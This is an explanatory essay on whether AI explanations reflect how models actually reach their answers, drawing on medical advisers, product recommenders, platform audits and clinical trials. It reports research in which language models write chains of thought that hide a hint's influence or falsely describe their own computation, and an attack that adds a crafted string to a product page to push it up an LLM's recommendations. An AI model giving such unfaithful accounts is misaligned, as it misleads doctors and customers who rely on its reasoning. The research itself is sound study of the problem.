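Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let $p(x,c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer, given question $x$ and chain of thought $c$. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint added, and $c_h$ the chain that the model writes when it sees the hint. Then

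$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c).$$

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% when the model sees no hint and uses a chain of thought written without it. If adding the hint but keeping that chain raises the probability to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If removing the hint but using a chain written with it gives 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. The indirect effect would be zero if the chain had no influence on the answer. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all the small models on all three sets of questions, using only chains that did not mention the hint. In some cases it was larger than the direct effect.

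Only 36% of the mentions of the hint reported by the language model used to detect them in the chains were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The researchers repeated two of their other tests using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

In reply, Barez and colleagues agree that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but argue that any notable amount of it is dangerous. A hint that changed the answer is causally important, so by their standard a faithful explanation must include it. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the rest of such a chain can be a true account of part of the computation. But the omitted hint matters a great deal to the doctor who wondered about coeliac disease. Her remark may have led the model to write more about the gut, and that text may have led it to coeliac disease. She would then be wrong to treat the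 answer as an independent opinion, even if every sentence she reads contributed to it.

Hint tests are also limited because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a model that always mentions planted hints may still give other reasons that had no effect on its answer, or leave out influences that nobody thought to plant.

### Testing the hospital's adviser

A hospital can combine these tests and avoid their main faults. It should first run the unchanged summary many times, because the other results can't be interpreted without knowing how often the answer changes by itself. It can then remove the doctor's suspicion from the summary, and change the cited findings one at a time and in pairs. Five findings make 10 pairs, which is manageable for a sample of cases. Replacing a low iron result with a normal one is often more informative than deleting it, because iron could still be low if the result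 is missing. The hospital also has to change every sentence that mentions the finding.

The results for the coeliac case might look like these invented figures.

| Summary given to the adviser | Coeliac disease ranked first |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 18 of 20 runs |
| Without the doctor's suspicion | 9 of 20 |
| Normal iron | 16 of 20 |
| Normal stools | 15 of 20 |
| Normal iron and normal stools | 3 of 20 |

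The iron and the stools both mattered, although the effect of changing either one alone was small enough to be due to chance. The doctor's suspicion also mattered, and an explanation that left it out would mislead her. The simplest remedy is to keep such remarks out of the model's input, or to run the case with and without them and show her both rankings. An online shop could test the reasons it gives the camper in the same way.

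Asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the remark would be quicker, but its reply would be another untested explanation. Zeng and colleagues found that models often mispredicted how a change to the prompt would affect their own outputs (cited in Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*).

The hospital should run these tests itself on the model version it uses, because the published results may not apply to that version. Researchers have reproduced the hint result on several generations of models, but the medical ablation results come only from 2025 commercial models and some smaller models. None of these studies covers the leading commercial models of autumn 2026, and the failed attempt to reproduce the answer-position effect shows that such results can go out of date.

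### Tracing a diagnosis inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers can look for the steps that its text leaves out. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's computation with a second network made of features, patterns of activity that people can often label, for example as "high blood pressure". They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others.

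In one case, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and abnormal liver tests. The model had to name one more symptom to ask about, and it chose disturbed vision. The graph showed that her findings activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that these features led to the question about her vision. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed those features in the original model, it instead proposed a symptom that fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. This ablation test on an internal step supports the claim that the model used a provisional diagnosis to choose its question.

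The same research also found that the model gave false accounts of how it reached its answers. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using a kind of lookup table for sums of numbers near those two. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. Another prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4, but the tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

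Such tracing gives a very partial picture. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only some of the mechanisms. The pregnancy case comes from one short prompt, written for the purpose and run on a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. It shows that a model can reach a diagnosis internally and use it, but not how often that happens, or whether the reasons in a longer answer match what the model did internally.

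Zaman and Srivastava used a cruder method, which converts a model's intermediate activity into the words it most resembles. In chains that never mentioned the professor, they still found words linked to the hint in this activity, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step. This suggests that the hint was active while the model wrote the chain, but it doesn't show that this activity changed the answer.

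Work in 2026 has so far mostly defined the problem rather than solved it. Barez and colleagues report that the most detailed methods need too much computation to apply to large models, and that less demanding methods give only coarse or correlational results. Most methods also examine one word fragment at a time, while a reasoning step covers whole phrases. Barez and colleagues cite 2026 research by Gao and colleagues, who trained models with most of their internal connections set to zero. The circuits in those models were easier to identify, but such a model would have to be far larger than an ordinary one to perform as well. Barez and colleagues also propose training a second model to recognise chains of thought that had no effect on the answer, although it is unclear whether it would learn anything meaningful.

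In medicine, Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that tested a model's internal representations causally.

### Cited sources as reasons that a doctor can check

A doctor can check some reasons without knowing how the model works. If the model cites a guideline as recommending a particular blood test for patients with unexplained low iron, she can read the guideline to see whether it does.

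A clinician has to confirm that the cited document exists, that it supports the sentence citing it, and that it applies to her patient. A genuine link confirms only that the document exists. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the cited sources supported the answers of several models. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support in the cited source.

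The rates for whole answers and for single statements can differ greatly. If each statement in a five-statement answer has an independent 10% chance of lacking support, the answer has a 41% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. A product advertised as having 90% accurate citations could therefore include a failed citation in about two of every five answers. GPT-4o and the other models in that study are now old, and current products may do better, but a hospital should ask for both rates, measured recently on medical questions.

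Citations also cover only part of an explanation. A guideline can support a general statement about low iron, but only the patient's record can show that her iron is low. Under the rubric by Jiang and colleagues, a plausible finding that isn't in the record counts as an unsupported claim, and documented findings, inferences and general medical knowledge should be clearly separated where confusing them would change the interpretation. An adviser could link each patient fact to its entry in the record and each medical claim to a passage, so that the doctor could check the two kinds of claim separately.

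If the adviser searches a fixed collection of guidelines, the hospital can also test whether a cited passage affected the ranking by withholding the passage and running the case again. If the ranking stays the same, the passage may have had no effect, or another document may have supplied the same information. To tell which, the hospital would have to withhold that document too.

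## Explaining why a product was recommended

Product reviews can help a customer judge whether a lamp would suit her, but only the shop's records and software can show why it was recommended and ranked above a stove. How much of this the shop can explain depends on the kind of recommender it uses.

### Products that the same people buy

Item-to-item recommendation looks for products that the same customers buy. Linden, Smith and York described Amazon's version in *Amazon.com Recommendations* (2003). The shop counts how many customers bought both products in a pair and calculates a similarity, often with the formula

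$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{n_{ab}}{\sqrt{n_a\,n_b}},$$

where $n_a$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of customers who bought each product and $n_{ab}$ is the number who bought both. Without the division, bestsellers would seem related to almost everything.

Suppose 1,000 customers of a shop, including the camper, bought a tent. The shop ranks two other products for her by each one's similarity to the tent plus half its profit margin.

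| | Stove | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought it | 400 | 100 |
| Customers who bought it and the tent | 200 | 80 |
| Similarity to the tent | 0.316 | 0.253 |
| Profit margin | 5% | 30% |
| Half the margin | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Ranking score | 0.341 | 0.403 |

The lamp is listed first, with the note "Because you bought a tent." That is true, since the shop found both the lamp and the stove through the tent, but it omits what decided their order. The tent purchase favoured the stove by 0.063, and the lamp came first only because its profit margin gave it an extra 0.125. The stove would have come first without the profit term, or if the lamp's margin had been below about 17.6%.

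To find out why the lamp beat the stove, the shop has to keep the tent in the camper's history and remove the profit term. An ablation test that deletes the tent instead would seem to confirm the note, but it removes the shop's reason to show her either product, so it can't explain why the shop ranked one above the other.

True figures can also mislead her. The shop could write that 80% of people who bought this lamp also bought her tent, compared with 50% of stove buyers. But she has chosen the tent and is wondering what else to get, so the more relevant figures are that 8% of tent buyers bought the lamp and 20% bought the stove.

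### Recommendations from matrix factorisation

Item-to-item similarity works directly from counts that anyone can check. Matrix factorisation instead learns a short list of numbers for each customer, $p_u$, and for each product, $q_i$, and predicts a rating as

$$\hat r_{ui}=\mu+b_u+b_i+p_u\cdot q_i.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_u$ allows for customers who rate everything generously, and $b_i$ allows for products that most people like. The last term multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. If the camper's list is (1.2, −0.5) and the stove's is (0.9, 0.2), this term adds 1.08 − 0.10 = 0.98 to the prediction.

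The data don't determine what any single number in a customer's or product's list stands for, because rotating all the lists by the same angle mixes the numbers but leaves every prediction the same. If we label the first number "outdoor cooking" after looking at the products that score high on it, a reason based on that label describes one arbitrary version of the model.

The shop can still truthfully tell the camper that her past ratings resemble those of people who liked the stove. To be more specific, it can remove one of her ratings at a time, recalculate her recommendations and report which removal lowered the stove's score most.

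Developers can also build the model so that its numbers have a meaning. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues, 2025) uses a film model that describes each user as a mixture of a few imaginary user types. The types' ratings must be on the same five-point scale as real ratings, and each user's shares must add up to one. If a user is 60% a type that would give a film 4.5 and 40% a type that would give it 3.5, the prediction is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.1. Anyone can follow that calculation, so the model is directly readable, like a points score.

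The names of the types are less reliable. A language model wrote a description of each type, such as "The Thrill Seeker" or "The Dark Explorer", from its predicted ratings, and had been told to make the descriptions clearly different. Manderlier and colleagues also chose the number of types. They used five as a compromise, although three predicted unseen ratings slightly better (a typical error of 0.83 points instead of 0.85). With three types, the same user would have been recommended much the same films but given a different description of her taste.

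### Ranking in several stages

Large platforms rarely use one formula from start to finish. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016) describes a system in which one network narrowed millions of videos to hundreds and a second ranked those, mainly by predicted watch time. A true explanation of the ranking would then be "we expected you to watch this for a long time", which does not mean the user was expected to be glad they watched it.

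A shop might start with a retrieval step that collects 500 products related to the camper's purchases or popular in her region, then filter out those that are out of stock. A ranking model then estimates how likely she is to buy each product and multiplies this by the profit. If the stove costs €60 and the lamp €40, the margins in the table give profits of €3 and €12. With a 6% chance that she buys the stove and a 2% chance that she buys the lamp, the expected profits are 18 and 24 cents, so the lamp ranks above the stove even though she is three times as likely to buy the stove. A last step limits how many products from one brand appear together and puts a paid listing in third place.

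Each step has its own true reason. "Related to your tent" explains why the lamp was retrieved, "in stock" explains why it passed the filter, and "higher expected profit" explains why it came first. For the product in third place, the only accurate reason may be that its seller paid. A shop that always displays the retrieval reason accurately explains why a product was among the 500 retrieved, but not why it was chosen from them.

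Chance can also be part of the reason for a recommendation. Manderlier and colleagues' program drew each user's three films at random from up to 20 good candidates, with better odds for higher predictions, instead of always showing the top three. This raised the number of different films recommended from 56 to 95 out of 100. If a user asked why she got one good film instead of another, the correct answer would sometimes be that the program drew it at random.

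If the ranking model is a large neural network, the shop needs feature attributions or reruns with changed inputs to explain its scores, and these have the same difficulties as in medicine. Some developers avoid this by running a simple recommender alongside the complex one and showing the simple one's reason when both choose the same product. This gives the customer a clear explanation, but the two systems may have chosen the product for different reasons, and the simple one doesn't account for profit unless its developers include it.

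### Reasons that sell and reasons that help people judge

Shops have a motive to give whichever reasons sell best, and the early experiments measured how persuasive those reasons were. Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, showed 21 different displays for a recommended film to 78 users of the film site MovieLens, who rated from 1 to 7 how likely each display would make them to see the film.

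The best display was a simple bar chart of how people with similar tastes had rated the film, with the good and the bad ratings grouped together. It averaged 5.25, compared with about 4.5 for displays that gave no reason. A statement that MovieLens had been right for this user 80% of the time averaged 5.19. Some displays scored lower than those that gave no reason, including the film's overall average rating, at 3.94. A detailed description of how the system worked averaged 4.64, barely better than giving no reason. A note that the film starred one of the user's favourite actors averaged 4.9, although MovieLens based its predictions on ratings and did not consider actors.

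So the ranking of the displays had little to do with how much they revealed about the system. In a second experiment, Herlocker and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people choose films they then liked, but could not show that the explanations helped.

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, argued that a good explanation should let a customer estimate how much she will like a product, even if she then decides against it. To test explanations by this standard, they asked 34 participants to rate a recommended book from the explanation alone, without seeing the title or author. The participants then read about the book itself and rated it again. The two ratings should be similar if the explanation informs people, but the first should be too high if it only promotes the book.

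The bar chart of similar readers' ratings, the most persuasive style in the MovieLens experiment, led people to overestimate how much they would like the books. Two other styles led to better estimates. One listed words from the book's description that matched the reader's tastes. The other listed books the reader had rated earlier and showed how much each had influenced the recommendation. Ideally, the system calculates that influence by removing the earlier book from the reader's history and recalculating the score, so the explanation gives the customer the results of an ablation test. The book experiment was small and covered no other products, but it suggests that a shop can help the customer by reporting its calculation.

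Later work on music found a similar gap between wanting to try something and liking it. Sharma and Cosley (2013) recommended artists to 237 people, with notes about who else liked each artist, such as how many of their friends did. The notes had some influence on people's interest in trying an artist, but this interest had little correlation with their ratings after listening to several songs.

A displayed reason may also change the opinion it is supposed to predict. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan summarise an experiment by Dan Cosley and colleagues in which a film site showed users predicted ratings that the researchers had randomly raised, lowered or left alone. The users' own ratings moved in the same direction as the alterations. A shop that displays "94% match for you" can therefore collect ratings that seem to confirm its prediction. But in the study by Manderlier and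 colleagues, people who received explanations rated the recommended films no differently from people who received none.

### Audits of Facebook and TikTok

Outsiders can sometimes control what goes into a platform's ranking formula, even though they usually can't see the formula itself. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) used this approach in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* to study Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" button. They collected more than 26,000 advertisements and their explanations from 35 people using a browser extension. They also bought their own advertisements, so they could compare the targeting they had chosen with the reason Facebook displayed.

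The explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Even when an advertiser had combined several characteristics, Facebook showed at most one of them besides basic facts such as age and location. The experiments suggested that it tended to choose the most common one. If an advertiser asked for people who use a mobile phone and are interested in a particular illness, the user might learn only about the phone. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive characteristic by adding a very common one. Some explanations also mentioned characteristics that the advertiser had never specified.

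The reason that most users share is close to the least informative one Facebook could give. "You use a mobile phone" is also true of nearly everybody who did not see the advertisement. The explanations also covered only the advertiser's request and left out Facebook's choice among all the advertisers who wanted to reach the same person. Facebook added more detail to these explanations in 2019, so the finding about a single characteristic describes the older version.

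Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) audited TikTok's "Why this video" feature in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*. They ran scripted automated accounts so they could check each displayed reason against what the account had done. Many reasons were generic, such as that a video was popular in the user's country. Others were wrong, such as that the user had commented on similar videos when the account had never commented on anything.

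Scripted accounts are good for catching this kind of error, because researchers don't need to know the algorithm to see that a comment that doesn't exist can't have influenced it. They provide much weaker evidence when the stated reason matches what the account did. If an account did like several camping videos, researchers can't tell from the account alone whether those likes put the next camping video in its feed. A regulator could find out by asking TikTok to rerun the ranking without those likes.

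### Reasons written by a language model

The older displays filled in fixed phrases, so a developer had to decide in advance which quantity each phrase reported. Language models can write a new sentence for every product, and many researchers have trained them to do so on customer reviews, which are plentiful. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) object that an explanation should give the system's reasons for recommending a product, whereas a review gives one customer's opinion after using it.

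Systems trained on reviews explained hotel recommendations with sentences such as "the pool is nice". One explanation of a film recommendation began by saying that its writer was no great fan of Mel Gibson. One hotel system repeated itself so much that only 5% of its sentences were distinct, compared with 98% in real reviews. Researchers often grade such text by how many words it shares with the customer's actual review, so a system can score well by imitating the review, regardless of how the recommender chose the product.

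FIRE, the alternative that Sani and colleagues propose, bases each explanation on the recommender's own prediction. A language model first extracts customers' needs and products' features from past reviews and groups them under readable labels. Boosted trees use these labels to predict whether a customer will like a product. SHAP then identifies the labels that affected the prediction most, and a language model turns them into a sentence. The predictions were about as accurate as those of the more complicated systems.

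The evidence that the sentences are faithful is weaker than the name suggests. In the main comparison, Sani and colleagues checked whether an explanation mentioned the same need and the same product feature as the customer's actual review. FIRE matched the need in 50% to 57% of cases, compared with 24% to 50% for the other systems. But a customer's later review can't show what influenced the prediction. An explanation might match the review without giving the system's actual reasons, or give those reasons accurately and not match because the customer cared about something else. FIRE also selects labels by the size of their effect, regardless of direction. Unless the language model also has information about the direction, it could present a feature that counted against a hotel as a reason to book it.

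Other work uses the word "faithful" for something weaker still. Mehta (2026), in *MATRAG*, describes a recommender in which several language models write a chain of reasoning and then an explanation. The faithfulness score is the share of claims in the explanation that follow from that chain and from retrieved facts about the product. The ranking itself comes from a weighted sum,

$$s=\alpha\,s_{\text{similar users}}+\beta\,s_{\text{product features}}+\gamma\,s_{\text{language model}}.$$

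The faithfulness score doesn't use any of the three weights. If a developer set $\gamma$ to zero, the language model's output would have no effect on the order, but the explanation could still score perfectly because it was consistent with the chain. The score is a useful check for invented product facts, but it doesn't test whether the explanation reflects how the products were ranked.

### Whether customers notice the difference

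Manderlier and colleagues tested how people react to explanations based on different sources. They split 326 students and university staff into four groups and gave each person three film recommendations. One group got no explanation. For the others, a language model wrote a sentence or two based on the recommendation model's user types, on films the person had rated highly, or on both. Manderlier and colleagues regard the sentences about past films as unfaithful, because the recommendation model works with user types and never compares a new film directly with an old one.

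People nevertheless rated the sentences about past films as more transparent than those based on user types, both for explaining the particular recommendation and for showing how the system worked, though the differences were small or negligible. In their comments, people liked seeing films they knew and complained that the sentences based on user types could have applied to any film or user.

That complaint is fair, and it weakens the comparison. For the supposedly faithful sentences, the language model was instructed not to mention the user types' weights, to sound like insightful advice and to "spark curiosity". One result said the user would love *Jurassic Park* for its "epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition", from which nobody could work out the calculation. The study therefore compared two kinds of promotional writing, one with better source material, and didn't test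 how people would respond to a plain report of the model. The sentences about past films also had some basis. A user's mixture of types comes from her earlier ratings, so those ratings did affect the recommendation, though not through the resemblances the language model described.

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) went further and withheld the true reasons from the language model. Their recommender finds films by following links, for example from *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, to the drama genre and then to *Dark Water*, another drama. In the baseline version, the language model received this path and turned it into a sentence. In another version, it received only the recommended film's title, a description of the user as somebody who occasionally watches films, and the aim of making the system more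 transparent. Without information about the user's specific preferences, the model made up claims about which films the user had watched or which genres they liked.

The 216 participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including transparency, satisfaction and whether the explanation would help them notice a wrong recommendation. The version without any true information about the user or the path got the highest average, 3.63, and the factual baseline got the lowest, 3.12. Fourteen language models that graded the same explanations also ranked the baseline last.

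Length probably explains part of this. The baseline explanations averaged a single sentence of about 28 words, while other versions ran to several sentences, and both people and language models rated longer explanations higher. The participants were also judging recommendations made for somebody else, and Wardatzky and colleagues accept that people may spot invented facts more easily in their own recommendations. The camper, for example, knows whether she bought a tent. But she could not check a false statement about the ranking in the same way, because she doesn't know the lamp's profit margin.

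A shop that chose among these five explanations by customer ratings would have dropped the only one that described how the system found the film.

### AI shopping assistants

A shopping assistant such as Amazon's Rufus answers questions and recommends products in conversation. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) separates recommenders in which the language model itself chooses the products from those in which it supports a conventional system. If a conventional system has already ranked the products and the language model only describes the top one, its reasons are post-hoc by design, and they can't include the profit term unless the shop gives it to the model. If the language model chooses, its stated reasons could be true, but they need the same tests as a stated diagnosis.

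Experiments show that an AI assistant's product choices depend on things it would hardly cite as reasons. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and let AI agents buy from it on a customer's behalf. They randomly varied each product's place on the page, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, so any consistent effect on the choices had to come from those changes. All the models favoured the top row, but the column they favoured varied by model. The models were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose one that the platform endorsed. When another AI agent made small changes to a product's description to appeal to the buyer, the product's share of sales could rise substantially.

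These agents worked for the buyer, so their bias against products labeled as sponsored is weak evidence of how a shop's own assistant would behave. The shop's owner can decide which paid products the assistant sees and whether it sees the label.

Sellers can also exploit the wording of a product's text. Wang and colleagues describe attacks that subtly change this text to move a product up or down, and they consider recommenders based on language models especially vulnerable. In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), Kumar and Lakkaraju added a specially calculated string of characters to the page of an invented coffee machine. When asked for affordable machines, the model normally left this one out because of its price, but with the string added, it usually recommended the machine first. An assistant manipulated this way can still give an explanation that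 describes the product's features accurately but doesn't mention the string that put it first.

Paid placement inside an answer is hard for customers to detect. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, gave 179 people a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, labelled advertisements or unlabelled ones. People had trouble noticing the advertisements, and they rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned about the advertising, they found it manipulative and intrusive. Asking customers whether they are happy with an assistant's advice would therefore miss the problem unless they had been told about the advertising.

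A shop can test its assistant much as a hospital can test its adviser. It can repeat the request unchanged, then shuffle the order of the products, reword their descriptions, and add or remove paid status, one change at a time. Suppose the assistant picks a stove in 17 of 20 runs when it is listed first and in 6 of 20 when it is listed fifth, and each time explains that the stove lights well in the cold. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain why the assistant picked the stove less often in fifth place.

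### What a shop could disclose

A shop that wants to give true reasons has to save them when it makes the recommendation. For each product it displays, it could record which purchase or search brought the product into consideration, the main parts of its ranking score, any payment, any random draw, and the software version. Without this record, any explanation written later is a guess, even if a language model words it fluently.

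The shop could use the record to fill in fixed phrases, each matching one stored fact. For the lamp, the note could read, "We suggested this because you bought a tent. More tent buyers chose the stove below, but we also consider our profit when we order the list." This doesn't reveal the margin or the formula, so it should be acceptable to a company that keeps both secret. The shop would probably sell fewer lamps with this note than with "Because you bought a tent", and if it wrote the note voluntarily, it would be at a disadvantage against competitors that didn't. In the EU, the duty to publish the main ranking parameters reduces that disadvantage a little, but it doesn't require a note under each product.

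With matrix factorisation or a neural network, the shop can write a different kind of note by rerunning the model without one of the customer's purchases: "Without your tent purchase, this lamp would have been 14th instead of 1st." The shop should compare the effects of removing several different purchases before choosing which to report. Otherwise, it may repeat Facebook's mistake of showing the most common factor instead of the one that distinguished this customer from others. If nothing in her history mattered much, "popular with most of our customers" is a good reason to give.

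The shop could also let the camper do some of the testing. It could give her a button that removes the tent from her history, or one that sorts the list without regard to profit. She would then see the stove move to the top, provided that the button changes the ranking and doesn't just hide the note.

An assistant should separate its claims about a product from its explanation of why it recommended that product. If it recommends a camping stove, "It weighs 400 grams" can link to the manufacturer's specifications, and "buyers found it reliable in the cold" can link to the reviews. The reason for the recommendation should come from the shop's record of why the assistant chose the stove, including any payment, in wording that the language model can't change. If the shop has no such record, it can leave the choice unexplained and let the assistant compare stoves on features that the customer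 can check.

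## Testing whether an explanation improves people's decisions

A hospital that has checked its explanations for faithfulness still doesn't know whether they help doctors make better decisions. To find out, it has to give doctors the same AI advice with and without the explanation and compare how often they reach the right answer. Doctors' opinions of the explanation can't replace this test, just as customers' ratings were a poor guide to whether a shop's reasons were true. Explanations have often made clinicians more confident, but in most trials they added little to the accuracy clinicians achieved with the AI's advice alone.

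### How trust can rise while accuracy falls

Suppose an AI system gives a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. Doctors who see only its advice follow it 95% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. When the system adds an explanation, those figures rise to 98% and 75%.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (80 cases) | 76 | 78.4 |
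| Wrong advice rejected (20 cases) | 8 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 83.4 |
| Advice followed, right or wrong | 88 | 93.4 |

The explanations made the system's advice more convincing, even when it was wrong. Doctors agreed with the system more often and would probably say they trusted it more, so a hospital that measured only trust or agreement would call the explanations a success. But doctors lost three correct decisions through overreliance (following the system when it is wrong) and gained only 2.4 by making better use of right advice.

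The calculation assumes that rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong decision and that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a correct one. This is true of a yes-or-no diagnosis, but when there are many possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject a wrong one and choose another wrong one. If only half of the rejections of wrong advice led to the right diagnosis, the totals would be 80 without explanations and 80.9 with them, a slight advantage for explanations.

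Under the original assumption, the share of correct decisions is

$$pa+(1-p)(1-b),$$

where $p$ is the share of cases in which the AI is right, $a$ is how often doctors follow right advice and $b$ is how often they follow wrong advice. Explanations raised $a$ by 3 points and $b$ by 15, so they help only if right advice is more than five times as common as wrong advice, which means an AI accuracy above 83.3%. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, the same explanations would raise the doctors' accuracy from 89.5% to 90.7%. A trial result therefore applies to a particular model's error rate, and a hospital should recalculate it after an update. It should also count missed cases and false alarms separately, because a missed melanoma matters more than an unnecessary biopsy.

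### What a sound trial includes

The researchers should assign doctors at random to four groups and give every group the same cases.

| What the doctors see | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| No AI | Shows how accurate the doctors are unaided |
| The AI's advice | Shows the effect of the advice |
| The same advice with its explanation | Shows what the explanation adds to the advice |
| The same advice with a scrambled explanation | Shows whether the content of the explanation matters |

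A scrambled explanation could be one generated for another patient who received the same diagnosis, so that it has the usual length and style. If it helps doctors as much as the real one, they are benefiting from something other than the explanation's content, perhaps from looking at each case for longer.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a study that lacked some of these groups. In it, 121 clinicians judged four cases using the Centor score, a standard points score for strep throat, and then four more using AI predictions and one of three kinds of supporting information. They were more accurate with the AI, but no group saw the predictions alone, so the advice itself may account for the improvement. The AI was also right in every case, so following it was never a mistake. In the invented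 example, a trial with only right advice would show explanations raising accuracy from 95% to 98%.

A trial needs many cases in which the AI's advice is wrong, because wrong advice can do great harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a mammography experiment in which inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overreliance from 60% to 75%, researchers need about 150 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each doctor sees four such cases, that takes at least 38 doctors per group, and probably more, because one doctor's decisions tend to be similar. If each sees ten, 15 doctors per group might be enough.

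Researchers can deliberately include more cases that the AI gets wrong. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a Japanese trial with 16 written cases, in which the AI's list of ten diagnoses included the right one in eight. In the invented example, an even split would give 67.5% and 61.5%, which exaggerates the harm from an AI that is right 80% of the time. Researchers should therefore report $a$ and $b$ separately and calculate the total from the AI's real error rate. Even then, doctors who keep catching mistakes may become warier than they would be on a ward.

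Researchers also have to confirm that the advice they present as wrong is actually wrong. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a study of safe and unsafe treatment recommendations for sepsis, first tested its six simulated cases on other doctors, who agreed with 93% of the safety ratings.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect and from incorrect to correct. Two groups can have the same average accuracy even when many decisions changed in both directions. Asking for a first decision may affect how a doctor uses the AI's advice, so every group with AI should be asked for one.

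A study should also report how accurate the AI is on its own. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Comparing only the two groups of doctors would not have shown that those with access to GPT-4 had much better advice available than they used.

### Heat maps and deliberately biased models

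*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. The 457 participants, who worked in hospitals in 13 American states, judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Everyone saw two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half also saw heat maps explaining the predictions.

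| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from a baseline of 73.0%. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't (the published figures are rounded), but the 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Even an effect at the top of that interval would have undone less than two thirds of the harm.

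University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its maps marked signs of age such as low bone density. A map that is bright over the bones is a good reason to doubt a diagnosis of pneumonia. But a clinician has to look at the map, know that it is supposed to show what influenced the model, and recognize that bones should not have. Regulators who expect explanations to expose biased models are relying on busy people to do all of this. The trial suggests that a roughly faithful explanation can fail to expose the bias.

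A study by Guo, Hamarneh and their colleagues had a similar result. They asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans each, with and without a model's help. The researchers had compared 16 explanation methods for truthfulness and chosen SmoothGrad, which makes a heat map by averaging the gradient maps of several slightly altered copies of an image. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heat map. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, and both were close to the model's own accuracy of 88.0%.

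This study also shows how reviews can overstate the benefit of explanations. Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of 34 studies as finding that explanations improved clinicians' decisions, and they cite this study's rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example. Nearly all of that rise came from the AI's prediction. A count can't show how often explanations help if it combines studies that compare explained AI with no AI and studies that compare it with unexplained AI.

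Only six of the 51 studies in that review explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong output. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew to be wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered the accuracy of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer. Both successful designs specifically targeted overreliance, either by deliberately adding friction to the decision or by presenting contrasting arguments.

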